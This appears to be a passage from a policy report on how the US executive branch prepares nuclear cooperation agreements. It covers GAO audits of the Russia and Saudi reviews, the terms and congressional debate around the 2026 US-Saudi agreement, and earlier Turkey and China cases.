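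State could also publish the intelligence agencies' overall judgement and keep the supporting evidence in the annex. The judgement on Saudi Arabia, as the press reported it, fits in one sentence and does not reveal any source. An official version would still embarrass a partner and strain relations, and the agencies would have to agree to declassify it. Section 123 does not prevent State from including such a sentence in the public statement, but it does not require one, and State does not have to disclose whether the agencies share its view that the safeguards are adequate.

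## What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO has examined three times how the executive branch prepares nuclear cooperation agreements. It looked at an agreement with Russia in 2009 and 2010, and at the negotiations with Saudi Arabia in 2020. Members of Congress requested all three audits.

### The Russia agreement of 2008

When President Bush sent the Russia agreement to Congress in May 2008, some members had doubts because of Russia's nuclear weapons, the size of its nuclear industry and its record of weak export controls. Russia then went to war with Georgia, and on 8 September Bush told Congress that, because of Russia's military action, his written determination that the agreement served US security was no longer in effect. The agreement could not enter into force without that determination, and Congress stopped considering it. Nothing in the statement or its annex had led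 Bush to withdraw the determination.

GAO carried out its first audit between June 2008 and June 2009. Its staff interviewed officials from State, Energy, the NRC and ODNI, read the statement and the classified annex, and compared two versions of the annex. GAO later explained that they did not look at the Defense Department's part because they did not know it had one.

The responsible officials at ODNI did not receive State's draft of the annex until 5 February, and State wanted comments by 15 February. This gave ODNI fewer than ten working days to consult five agencies and combine their answers. The draft was also poorly sourced, so the agencies needed longer to verify some of its points.

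ODNI officials told GAO that their comments were mostly technical because the agencies did not have time for a more substantive analysis, such as whether the annex should have covered additional issues. This is probably the most serious finding in the 2009 report. A reviewer in a hurry can correct a wrong date or an overstated claim, but noticing a missing subject takes time to think about what else the agencies know.

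State disputed part of this account, saying that the comments had arrived on 4 March, 18 days after the deadline, and that nobody had asked for an extension. The agencies therefore took about four weeks, although they may not have known at the start that they could take that long. State also said that it had learned of the sourcing problem only through the audit. ODNI replied that it had told State about the problem when it sent the comments, and asked GAO to correct its draft report. GAO printed both accounts without deciding between them.

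Part of the problem was that the officials who wrote the annex had no direct contact with those who checked it. ODNI communicated with State's nonproliferation bureau only through its own Office of Legislative Affairs. ODNI officials did not know how State had used their comments, and they received the final annex only after it had gone to Congress.

State had not marked the April version of the annex as a draft, so the NRC's commissioners took it to be final when they voted. State told them afterwards that it was not. The NRC asked for an updated copy on 29 July and received it on 31 July, 11 weeks after the agreement went to Congress.

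GAO compared the two versions and found that State had updated some points with new information, added a significant amount of text elsewhere, and deleted some information. The public does not know whether the changes made the agreement look more or less risky.

The commissioners decided not to vote again. One told GAO that the changes would not have altered his vote, but that the commission should base its decisions on the most complete information available. State officials also said that the changes would not have affected the outcome. They accepted responsibility for the missing label, but argued that the NRC should have made sure it had the latest text before voting.

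State attributed the haste to the congressional calendar, because the administration wanted Congress to have at least 90 days of continuous session before it adjourned for the 2008 elections. GAO cited a Congressional Research Service estimate that the expected adjournment date, 26 September, would have been only the 77th day. GAO did not check this count. If it was right, the 90 days would not have been completed despite the haste unless Congress returned after the elections or changed how it scheduled its breaks.

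GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of State:

- clarify what each agency does in the review;
- write down the procedures, and let the intelligence agencies see the final annex before it goes to Congress;
- give the NRC enough time and the final documents before it votes.

State agreed cautiously. It wrote in its letter that the problems had not prevented it from carrying out its responsibilities, and that it would "consider" more formal procedures after talking to the other agencies.

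### The same agreement in 2010

President Obama sent the Russia agreement back to Congress on 10 May 2010. He had concluded that the situation in Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia's cooperation with the United States on Iran justified resubmitting the agreement. Two House members asked GAO to examine the new review, which it did between June and September. This time its staff also interviewed Defense officials.

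Some things had improved. State gave the NRC at least two weeks with the documents, as the NRC had asked. State marked its drafts clearly, and the commissioners voted on 22 April on the same texts that went to the President. Energy officials had started working with State on the statement about three weeks before the formal request for concurrence. The Secretary of Energy concurred by 23 April.

ODNI had only one week, but its officials told GAO that this was reasonable because the agencies had done most of the analysis in 2008, on a very similar top-secret annex. However, ODNI had previously complained that the 2008 review was too short for substantive analysis. If the agencies relied on that review in 2010, they may never have done the deeper work. GAO noted that ODNI's two answers differed, but did not ask whether anyone had gone back to the questions left over from 2008.

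The Defense Department fared worst. State sent it the documents on 9 April and asked for comments by 20 April. On the morning of 16 April, State emailed to ask for them by 2 p.m. that day, and said it would assume approval if it heard nothing within 24 hours. The new deadline cut the review from 12 days to eight.

The Defense Department wanted the views of the US European Command, the military headquarters whose area includes Russia, but the command could not comment in time. Defense officials also described phone calls from National Security Council staff urging them to finish quickly. They told GAO that their review was incomplete, although the department approved the documents.

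Shortening the deadline had no obvious benefit for the administration. The original date, 20 April, was already before the NRC's vote and the Energy Secretary's concurrence, and almost three weeks before the agreement went to Congress. GAO reported no reason for the change other than the administration's wish to keep to its timetable.

Defense officials also said the drafts contained blank spaces, placeholder text and highlighted passages, with no explanation of what was missing or who would fill it in. State replied that it had explained the highlighting in its email, which marked the differences between the 2008 and 2010 versions of the top-secret annex, but this does not account for the blanks. If some of the missing text was substantive, Defense approved the statements without seeing all of their substance.

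GAO also called the intelligence review incomplete. ODNI had sent the statement and both annexes to six agencies or offices and told them to review all three documents, but the Energy Department's intelligence office skipped the secret annex, partly because it normally handled only top-secret material. GAO did not report that any of the other five had missed it. The intelligence agencies again did not see the final documents before Congress received them.

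### The arguments over written procedures

State wrote no procedures in the ten months between the first audit and the start of the 2010 review. When GAO began its second audit in June 2010, State officials said they had more pressing work. A month later they had a draft, and on 18 August they gave GAO the finished version, more than three months after the agreement had gone to Congress. The second audit probably helped speed up the work.

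The procedures listed the offices at Energy, Defense and the NRC that would receive each document. They provided for State to consult ODNI but did not specify how or how often. They named the Energy Department's intelligence office without specifying what it had to review, although its misunderstanding about the secret annex had occurred only a few months earlier. State had asked Energy, Defense and the NRC to approve the procedures but had not given ODNI a chance to comment.

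State made several objections to the 2010 findings, and GAO published them with its answers:

- **Defense had approved the documents.** GAO added this to its report, but kept the finding that Defense considered its own review incomplete.
- **State had not known that Defense wanted a way to settle disagreements.** GAO replied that Defense officials had raised the point with its staff in an interview on 11 August.
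- **State could not tell other agencies how to run their internal reviews.** GAO accepted this, but said that a common procedure could still help them to coordinate.
- **The lack of written procedures had not caused the problems.** GAO disagreed, and said that instructions in an email were no substitute for procedures.

State had a point about what caused the problems. A written deadline would not have protected Defense when the White House was in a hurry, because the National Security Council can set a shorter one. But procedures could have prevented the confusion over the secret annex, which came from a misunderstanding about who should read what. The NRC's experience also supports GAO's position, since both State and NRC officials partly credited the commission's own procedures for the better review in 2010.

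ODNI had a different objection. It thought that it, rather than State, should decide how the intelligence agencies take part. GAO answered that it had meant the agencies to settle this together. ODNI also said that it did not need to see the final statement and annexes. GAO still recommended a final check, which it called good government and not onerous, but added that the intelligence agencies could decide to skip it.

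ODNI also said that Energy's analysts had looked at the secret annex. GAO replied that officials from the analysts' office had said several times in a July meeting that their job was to review only the top-secret annex.

### Which recommendations took effect

GAO tracks its recommendations and closes each one when it considers the matter finished. The table shows how it closed the recommendations from all three audits.

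| Audit | Recommendation | GAO's decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Clarify each agency's role | Implemented | State's August 2010 procedures and a 2012 law |
| 2009 | Write procedures, with a final look for the intelligence agencies | Implemented | The same procedures and law |
| 2009 | Give the NRC time and final documents | Implemented | The NRC had both in 2010 |
| 2010 | Give all reviewers adequate time | Implemented | Two later agreements and the 2012 law |
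| 2010 | Consider conflicting views between agencies | Not implemented | State thought its existing procedures sufficient |
| 2010 | Clarify the intelligence agencies' role, with a final look unless they decline it | Implemented | The 2012 law |
| 2020 | Brief the foreign affairs committees regularly | Implemented | State described its new briefings in 2021 |

The details of the record are less favorable than the table suggests. To judge whether reviewers now had enough time, GAO looked at the agreements with Vietnam and the IAEA that followed the Russian one. The NRC said it had enough time. Energy said that needing its Secretary's signature guaranteed enough time. Defense reported no problems but had no data on how long it had been given to review the agreements, and GAO accepted the lack of complaints as sufficient evidence.

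State never added a way to handle disagreements. In August 2014 its officials told GAO that the existing process could deal with conflicting views, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. This gap matters more than the others because disagreement between agencies is often the best warning that a judgement is uncertain. Agencies could still take a dispute to the National Security Council, but Defense officials had felt pressure from the Council to finish.

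The 2012 law is Section 305 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its version of the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011), justified the section by citing GAO's findings that the intelligence agencies had too little time, that guidance was poor, and that it was unclear whether State had fully used the agencies' comments.

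The committee wanted the Director of National Intelligence to co-author the unclassified statement. State would have kept the two existing parts, on legal consistency and the adequacy of safeguards, and the Director would have written a third, on the partner's export controls for nuclear-related goods. The public text would then have included an intelligence assessment under the Director's name.

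Congress enacted a narrower provision. The final wording, printed in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011), leaves the statement to State and requires the Director to provide a separate addendum to the President and the intelligence and foreign affairs committees. The addendum must analyse the partner's nuclear export controls, its interactions with other countries of proliferation concern, and any actual or suspected transfers to them of nuclear, missile or dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). The law does not require a public version.

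With the addendum, the intelligence agencies no longer depend on State to pass on everything they know about a partner's exports. But the law does not give them a minimum period to review State's drafts, or entitle them to see the final statement and annex. GAO still treated the addendum as resolving its concerns about ODNI's review time and role. That conclusion was generous on review time, since the agencies could still receive a poorly sourced annex with a ten-day deadline. It was easier to defend on the final check, which ODNI had said it did not want.

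### What Congress learned about the Saudi talks

In April 2019, GAO began an audit of the negotiations with Saudi Arabia at the request of Senators Robert Menendez and Marco Rubio. The audit covered the period before State had a finished agreement to assess. Since 2008, Section 123 has required the President to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" of nuclear cooperation negotiations. Former congressional staff who helped draft this requirement said it was meant to prepare the committees to consider an eventual agreement.

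The State and Energy departments withheld most of the information the auditors wanted, including the dates of meetings with Saudi officials and who attended. The National Security Council declined an interview. According to GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), the auditors had to narrow their objectives and rely heavily on more than 30 other people, including former officials, congressional staff and industry representatives.

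From interviews and documents, GAO identified eight US-Saudi contacts between 2012 and 2019 in which nuclear cooperation was discussed, and five more in which it may have been discussed. Many of the contacts involved the Secretary of Energy, and GAO could not establish whether the State Department had authorised or known about all of them. The law gives State the lead in "negotiations" but does not define the word, so officials could argue that meetings without State were not negotiations.

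The administration told Congress little of this. GAO found only two briefings on the Saudi talks for the staff of the foreign affairs committees before 2019, in December 2017 and January 2018. The two governments held formal negotiations in London in March 2018. As far as GAO could tell, neither committee had another briefing on the subject for more than a year.

One former committee staff member learned of the London talks from a press article a few days beforehand. Another said that since late 2017 the agencies had provided information only when members used forceful measures, such as holding up nominations. One former staff member disagreed that things had been better in the past, saying the agencies had shared too little then too.

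Officials also gave contradictory reasons for their silence. Once, they told committee staff they had no duty to report because the United States was not in negotiations. In September 2019, an assistant secretary of state said at a hearing that he could not give details because negotiations were continuing.

GAO said it could not determine whether the committees had been kept fully and currently informed, because State refused to describe what it had told them. It did not conclude that the administration had broken the law. A government has good reason to protect its bargaining position, but it can do that by briefing the committees privately. State's secrecy towards GAO is harder to justify, since the auditors had asked for basic facts such as dates and attendance.

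Congress could most easily have influenced the terms during these years. In September 2019 the Energy Secretary wrote to his Saudi counterpart that an agreement would have to include an Additional Protocol and a commitment to forgo enrichment and reprocessing while it was in force. By 2026 the administration had told Congress of an agreement that did not require the Additional Protocol and might allow some enrichment, Davenport (2026) reported in *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. Because a proliferation statement arrives with the finished agreement, it comes too late for members to argue about such a change during negotiations.

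GAO recommended that State commit to regular, substantive briefings, and suggested that Congress write a schedule for them, perhaps quarterly, into the Atomic Energy Act. State agreed to the recommendation, and by July 2021 it was contacting committee staff every quarter and holding briefings every few months, with more content than before. GAO closed the recommendation based on State's own account.

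The two senators said they would "explore legislative changes", according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 19*. Unless Congress sets the schedule in law, the briefings depend on State's willingness to continue them.

### Did GAO test the conclusions?

None of GAO's three audits tested whether a statement's conclusions were right. In 2009 and 2010, GAO examined who had reviewed the documents, for how long, and whether the reviewers had the correct versions. It judged this against general standards of good administration, such as its own 2005 guidance on how agencies should work together. It did not say whether the Russia agreement met the legal criteria or had adequate safeguards. In 2020 there was no Saudi statement to examine, and State would not say whether it had started writing one.

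Three of the people GAO interviewed in 2020 doubted that the process would adequately assess Saudi risks. They wanted the statement to address Saudi officials' remarks about acquiring nuclear weapons. One interviewee pointed out that the 2012 law requires the intelligence agencies to analyse a partner's export controls but not whether it intends to build a weapon. State officials agreed that the requirement was limited, but said they consulted the agencies more widely than the law obliged them to.

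These are opinions from a small group, and GAO found many of its interviewees through referrals. But the point about the law is correct, based on its text. For a country like Saudi Arabia, which has few nuclear exports to control, the addendum could be thorough and still miss the main concern.

The audits show that approval by several agencies is weak evidence of a deep review. Defense approved the 2010 documents although it considered its own review incomplete, and State was prepared to treat silence as approval. In 2008 the NRC's commissioners voted unanimously on a text that changed soon afterward. Congress could reasonably have read each approval as a sign that experts had studied the final documents and found them sound.

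The audits also cast doubt on how much the statements draw on what the government knows. In the UAE statement, State gave an assurance that it had considered everything relevant it knew, but that assurance is only as reliable as the process that brings information to State. In the Russian case, the intelligence agencies had not had time to consider what was missing.

These findings don't prove that the conclusions about Russia were wrong. No official told GAO that the safeguards were inadequate, and the NRC commissioner who criticised the process would have voted the same way. A rushed review can still reach the right answer, especially if the agencies already know the country well. Even careful reviewers can misjudge what a government will do in 20 years.

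The evidence is also narrow. Both detailed audits concern one agreement with a country that already had nuclear weapons, and both reviews were done under White House pressure to meet a deadline. In its later check on the Vietnam and IAEA agreements, GAO looked only at time and consultation. Reviews of less urgent agreements may have gone better, or may have received less attention because nobody in Congress was asking questions.

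Testing the conclusions themselves would take a different kind of audit. Analysts outside State could assess a partner from the same evidence before reading State's assessment, and GAO could then compare the two. This could be done while Congress was still reviewing an agreement, if the analysts had the necessary clearances and the agencies cooperated more than they did in 2019. Auditors could also compare what State expected in statements from the 1980s and 1990s with what the partners did, but this would be slow and would reveal little about recent agreements.

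## The Saudi statement of 2026

No statement existed when GAO examined the Saudi negotiations in 2020. The State Department completed one in 2026, for an agreement that breaks with American practice on inspections and uranium enrichment. Saudi Arabia has not adopted an Additional Protocol, so the President had to meet the requirements of a separate law before he could send the statement to Congress.

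### The report that had to come first

That law is Section 1264 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020. It bars sending a statement for such a country until 90 days after the President justifies the agreement to congressional committees. Section 1264 does not give the committees a vote, so the President can go ahead after the 90 days without their approval.

The Trump administration sent its report in November 2025. According to FDD (2026), the administration argued that American companies would be central to the Saudi programme and that special safeguards involving the IAEA would provide enough verification wherever sensitive cooperation occurred. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS, that the administration had listed enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing as possible areas of cooperation.

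The committees therefore knew eight months before the signing that the administration had dropped the Additional Protocol and might accept enrichment. This was more warning than they had received during the earlier talks that GAO audited, but it came after the negotiations had ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) notes that the two governments signed a declaration "on the Completion of Negotiations" during the Saudi crown prince's visit that November, before the committees received the report with the administration's justification.

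Reuters saw a copy of the report in February 2026 and reported on its contents. Newsmax's *US Removing Guardrails From Proposed Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives 22 February as the earliest date the administration could submit the agreement. The administration waited another six months, so Section 1264 did not in practice determine when it submitted the agreement.

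### From signature to submission

Most of the dates below come from documents that the Arms Control Association (2026) reviewed.

- **16 July 2026:** President Trump signed the determination that the agreement would promote US security without putting it at unreasonable risk.
- **20 July:** Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement.
- **22 July:** Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, signed it, and Trump announced it.
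- **23 July:** Trump wrote on social media that approval was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition.
- **24 August:** Trump sent the agreement and the statement to Congress.

Congress printed the package as House Document 119-191. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, dates the submission to 24 July. The month is almost certainly wrong, because the letter to the Speaker of the House is dated 24 August and the Associated Press also uses that date.

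The administration disclosed little about the terms when it announced the agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relied on people familiar with the deal, and NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) relied on an internal memo. A source told CNN that the text was classified when it went to Congress. The administration had declassified it by 4 September, according to FDD. For about a month after the signing, the public therefore had to rely on press reports for the terms.

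### The path to enrichment

The agreement runs for 30 years and allows exports of reactors, equipment and low-enriched uranium. Saudi Arabia may not reprocess spent fuel without US approval. For enrichment, the agreement sets out a sequence:

1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, which turns processed uranium ore into the gas that enrichment plants use.
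2. After the study, they may agree in writing to allow enrichment up to 5% uranium-235.
3. A second study could lead them to raise the limit to 20%, for fuel used in some advanced reactors.

The 5% limit is less reassuring than it sounds because, as FDD points out, enriching uranium to between 3% and 5% already takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

The agreement provides a route for the United States to transfer enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, though according to the memo that NPR saw, the United States has no obligation to do so. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred such technology directly to a country without nuclear weapons. Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, and he is right to the extent that nobody may enrich uranium covered by the agreement until both governments consent.

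The two governments left open how an enrichment plant would operate. Press reports describe a "black box" that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The published text commits the parties only to developing "arrangements and procedures" later. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. The published text does not confirm this.

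Because of these gaps, the State Department had to judge under clause (B) whether the agreement's controls were adequate before any controls on an enrichment plant existed. It could assess the procedure for deciding on a plant, but not the plant itself.

It is also unclear whether Congress would receive a second statement before a plant went ahead. Amending the agreement would normally require a new statement. If the executive branch instead treated its consent as a subsequent arrangement, a statement would be required only if one of the agencies involved saw a significant proliferation risk.

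### Inspections at covered sites

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009. Until 2024 it also had a Small Quantities Protocol, as the UAE once did. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out in place of an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the bilateral agreement before any cooperative nuclear activity begins.

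The bilateral agreement gives inspectors some useful new powers. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the nuclear agreement must take place at a "covered site". Saudi Arabia must list these sites for the IAEA, describe the buildings and provide a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Inspectors need to give only 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours' if already on site.

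The main differences from an Additional Protocol, as the Arms Control Association describes them, concern places where the two countries do not cooperate.

| | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Covered sites only | Nuclear-related sites across the country, including some with no nuclear material |
| Undeclared sites | No clear right of access. The two governments consult the IAEA if a visit to a covered site leaves a question open. | Inspectors can ask for access to resolve inconsistencies or check for secret work |
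| Uranium mining and milling | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia does the work alone | Included |
| Environmental sampling | At specific locations | Also over wide areas |

In the statement, the State Department wrote that the bilateral agreement would give "added confidence against the possible diversion of material" for a nuclear explosive. That fits clause (B), which does not cover a secret plant built without American help.

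Enrichment weakens this defence. Saudi engineers might learn something from an American plant and use the knowledge at a hidden one, which would be the misuse of assistance that clause (B) covers. The Arms Control Association thinks information could leak through the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator or the declarations Saudi Arabia must make to the IAEA. Inspectors confined to covered sites would struggle to find the hidden plant.

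### What the State Department wrote and left out

The Arms Control Association opposes the agreement as written but accepts that the department addressed all nine criteria in the statement. Its objections and FDD's are mostly about the rest of the department's reasoning.

**Saudi intentions.** The department acknowledged that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had made "concerning public statements" about matching an Iranian bomb, but also cited Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful nuclear energy and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. FDD thinks this downplays the threat. The crown prince has said that Saudi Arabia does not want a bomb unless Iran gets one, which is compatible with those commitments. They are therefore weak evidence of what he would do if Iran got a bomb, which is the case that worries the critics.

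**Reports of undeclared work.** In 2020, Western officials told the press that China had helped Saudi Arabia build a plant to process uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder that can be processed further into reactor fuel or weapons material. Other reports described a possible undeclared site near al Uyaynah. The department recorded that Saudi Arabia had denied the claim about the plant and declined to comment on the site.

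The reports may be wrong, and the Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty commitments. The Congressional Research Service notes that Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards agreement requires it to declare a plant of this type. With an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to visit either location to check. The bilateral agreement would cover neither location unless the two countries chose to cooperate there.

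The department wrote that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". This is franker than anything in the UAE statement's two paragraphs on export controls. The gap is relevant to the proposed enrichment plant, since centrifuge parts often have industrial uses too, and to the American AI chips that Saudi companies are buying.

Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have advised members to export enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. They make an exception for a country that, "pending this", has suitable safeguards arrangements with the IAEA, including regional ones approved by the IAEA's board. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies. A critic could reply that "pending" implies that the country is moving toward an Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has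 refused. According to the Arms Control Association, the department did not discuss in the statement how the agreement's departure from the guidelines might affect them.

The guidelines are not binding and the United States has not yet agreed to export the technology, so the department may have thought the question premature. But the United States pushed for the 2011 rule, and other suppliers could use an exception for Saudi Arabia to justify exceptions of their own.

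FDD criticises the department for not examining whether Turkey, Egypt or the UAE would seek enrichment in response. The UAE has a particular reason to seek it, because its 2009 agreement promises it equal terms. Section 123a does not require the department to consider other countries, which may explain the omission.

### The intelligence assessment and the side letters

On 25 September 2026, the Washington Post revealed the intelligence agencies' judgement that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons. The Post's sources said the State Department seemed more confident in both the safeguards and Saudi assurances, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*.

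World Israel News' *US intel warns Saudis haven't ruled out nuclear weapons* (2026) adds that the agencies did not conclude that Saudi Arabia had decided to build a bomb or was trying to build one. They reportedly judged only that it had not ruled out nuclear weapons, which anyone who took the crown prince's interviews at face value could also have concluded. The new information was that the agencies had not treated Saudi Arabia's pledges as settling the matter, whereas the State Department had apparently given them more weight. The Post's sources were anonymous and the CIA declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was or how much the agencies and the State Department disagreed.

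The two confidential side letters are harder for outsiders to assess because even their subjects are uncertain. One reportedly covers the preference for American nuclear suppliers. The Arms Control Association suspects the letters may also include details of the black box and the ten-year waiting period.

The administration refused the September request by senators, including the Republicans John Kennedy and Rand Paul, to declassify the letters, according to *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Jeff Merkley, the Democratic senator leading the opposition to the agreement, said he had read the letters and saw no reason for the secrecy, but could not explain why. Todd Young, a Republican, accepted that governments sometimes need secrets, but thought members should be suspicious of side deals to such an important agreement.

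### Arguments over approval

The administration argues that without the agreement, Saudi Arabia might buy reactors from Russia or China. Saudi Arabia has invited bids for two large reactors, and the approved bidders include Russia's Rosatom and the China National Nuclear Corporation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the agreement would keep these competitors out of the programme, earn American companies billions of dollars, and give the United States contractual rights and people on the ground. The administration also says that the agreement contains all the terms the Atomic Energy Act requires.

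Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. His support is probably the administration's strongest evidence, since his agency would carry out the inspections. But the agency also says the Additional Protocol gives much greater assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear work. Both statements can be true, because the bilateral agreement gives inspectors more access than they have now in Saudi Arabia but less than they have in the UAE.

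Critics compare the agreement with the one the United States had previously sought, which would have included an Additional Protocol and barred enrichment. Rubio supported those terms as a senator and co-wrote a bill to require them. FDD notes that there is no public evidence that Russia or China ever offered Saudi Arabia enrichment. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with lifetime fuel contracts, so it would have little commercial reason to help customers make their own fuel. Competition from Russia and China is therefore a good argument for selling reactors, but a much weaker one for opening a route to enrichment.

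The critics also expect the agreement to complicate talks with Iran, which the United States has been fighting since early 2026. Matthew Bunn, a proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, rejects the comparison because he believes Iran is determined to build a bomb and that inspectors would notice if Saudi Arabia changed course. His second point holds only if the Saudis misuse a site that inspectors can visit.

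Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) takes the middle position of accepting the agreement but adding protections. Congress could do this through a joint resolution of approval that makes exports conditional on an Additional Protocol, or through a separate law. It did something similar for China. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also accepts conditions as an alternative to disapproval. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress also used its control of spending to limit Export-Import Bank support for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom met nonproliferation conditions.

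Trump could veto a law that added conditions, just as he could veto a resolution of disapproval. But the administration could impose a condition without Congress. Enrichment under the agreement needs written US consent, so this administration or a later one could withhold consent until Saudi Arabia adopted an Additional Protocol. Withholding consent would give the US less leverage if Saudi Arabia really can turn to other suppliers after ten years.

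### Congress and entry into force

Merkley and Ed Markey, another Democratic senator, introduced a joint resolution of disapproval, which they announced on 15 October, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026). On 1 December they said they expected a Senate vote within days. The vote was still pending when ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) appeared on 4 December. Congressional aides from both parties expected it to be close but doubted that there would be enough votes to override a veto. Republicans controlled both chambers until January.

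In early December, the agreement was not in force. The review period was due to end on 14 December, and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Once the review ends, the President may bring an agreement into force but does not have to. Merkley said the two governments still had to exchange several documents. Trump was still insisting that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, but the White House did not answer when CNN asked how he would stop the signed agreement from taking effect.

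Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Markey and Merkley have promised to keep trying to stop or restrict the agreement in the new Congress, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes, but committees can hold hearings and demand documents without his approval.

### What the public learned, and how

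The statement was only one of several sources of public information about the agreement.

| Information | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The administration had dropped the Additional Protocol | Press accounts of the November 2025 report, later confirmed by the agreement |
| The two studies, and the 5% and 20% limits | The text of the agreement |
| Weak Saudi export controls, and the official position on the two reported sites | The statement |
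| The intelligence agencies' view of Saudi intentions | Anonymous sources |
| The black box and the ten-year waiting period | Anonymous sources, not officially confirmed |

The statement seems to have changed few minds. Kennedy said on television on 26 July, a month before Congress received it, that he was not comfortable with the agreement. James Risch, the Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. He later assured wavering colleagues that this one had sufficient safeguards, although it does not meet that standard. When Markey argued against the agreement in October, he cited US intelligence's view of Saudi intentions, which the public knew about only from the leak.

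The legal duty to send a statement probably mattered more than what the State Department wrote in it. Under Section 1264, the administration had to justify dropping the Additional Protocol, because the review could not start without a statement. Members of Congress then had until December to question officials, and the State and Energy Departments briefed senators and their aides several times in November. None of this had changed the agreement's terms by early December.

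## Whether earlier statements affected decisions: Turkey, China and India

The Saudi statement is too recent to check its findings against events, but the agreements with Turkey, China and India are old enough to show whether an assessment delayed or changed a deal, and whether its judgement proved correct.

### Turkey: signed in 2000, sent to Congress in 2008

The United States and Turkey signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 26 July 2000, after President Clinton had approved it and made the required determination. President Bush later told Congress, in a message printed in the White House's *House Document 110-90* (2008), that "immediately after signature" US agencies received information implicating private Turkish entities in activities directly relating to nuclear proliferation. The information called into question the conclusions in the statement and its classified annex. The agreement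 stayed in the executive branch while officials reviewed the assessment.

Bush sent the agreement with Turkey to Congress in January 2008, seven and a half years after it was signed. He wrote that the review was complete and that his administration had evaluated what the Turkish government did about the entities after American officials alerted it. The Secretaries of State and Energy and the members of the NRC were confident that the issues had been "sufficiently resolved". Bush did not name the entities, and the grounds for this confidence were in the classified annexes. The agreement took effect on 2 June 2008.

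The original judgement therefore held only briefly after the signing. The State Department had not found the problem while writing the statement, and the delay began with intelligence that arrived afterwards.

The statement still had some effect, because the President could not submit the agreement without one and officials no longer trusted the one they had. That gave them a specific document to re-examine. But the separate duty to determine that an agreement poses no unreasonable risk might have stopped it anyway, as it stopped the Russia agreement in 2008, when Bush withdrew his determination. Nothing the two administrations published shows which duty mattered more.

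The review may not explain the whole delay either. According to a leaked cable, U.S. Embassy in Ankara's *07ANKARA2024* (2007), Turkey ratified the agreement only in January 2005, so it took more than four years to finish its own part. Turkish officials, who had an interest in stressing the harm, complained that the wait was holding up joint projects, including the replacement of highly enriched reactor fuel with low-enriched fuel. If they were right, a delay over proliferation concerns also slowed work that would have reduced proliferation risk.

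The delay gave the United States time to press Turkey over the entities' conduct, but Congress received the same agreement that the two governments had signed in 2000.

### China: the conditions of 1985

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which still wrote the statements in 1985, reached "a favorable net assessment" of the controls in the first agreement with China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (August 2015) quotes officials' memoranda that were less favorable. The agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, told President Reagan that China had "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American supplies. The two governments would have to work out other ways to verify peaceful use before any exports.

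Thomas Roberts, the acting chairman of the NRC, agreed that the text met the legal requirements but doubted "the adequacy of certain assurances" from China. He would have preferred a clear statement that China needed US consent to reprocess or enrich American-supplied fuel. His memorandum was classified at the time, and Reagan did not mention these concerns when he sent the agreement to Congress.

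Members of Congress had their own reasons for doubt. Senator Alan Cranston had reported in 1984 that Chinese technicians were at a suspected nuclear weapons facility in Pakistan. Representative Edward Markey objected that some of China's promises were only oral. He also objected that an American ambassador had written down his own understanding of them in a classified paper that Chinese officials declined to sign.

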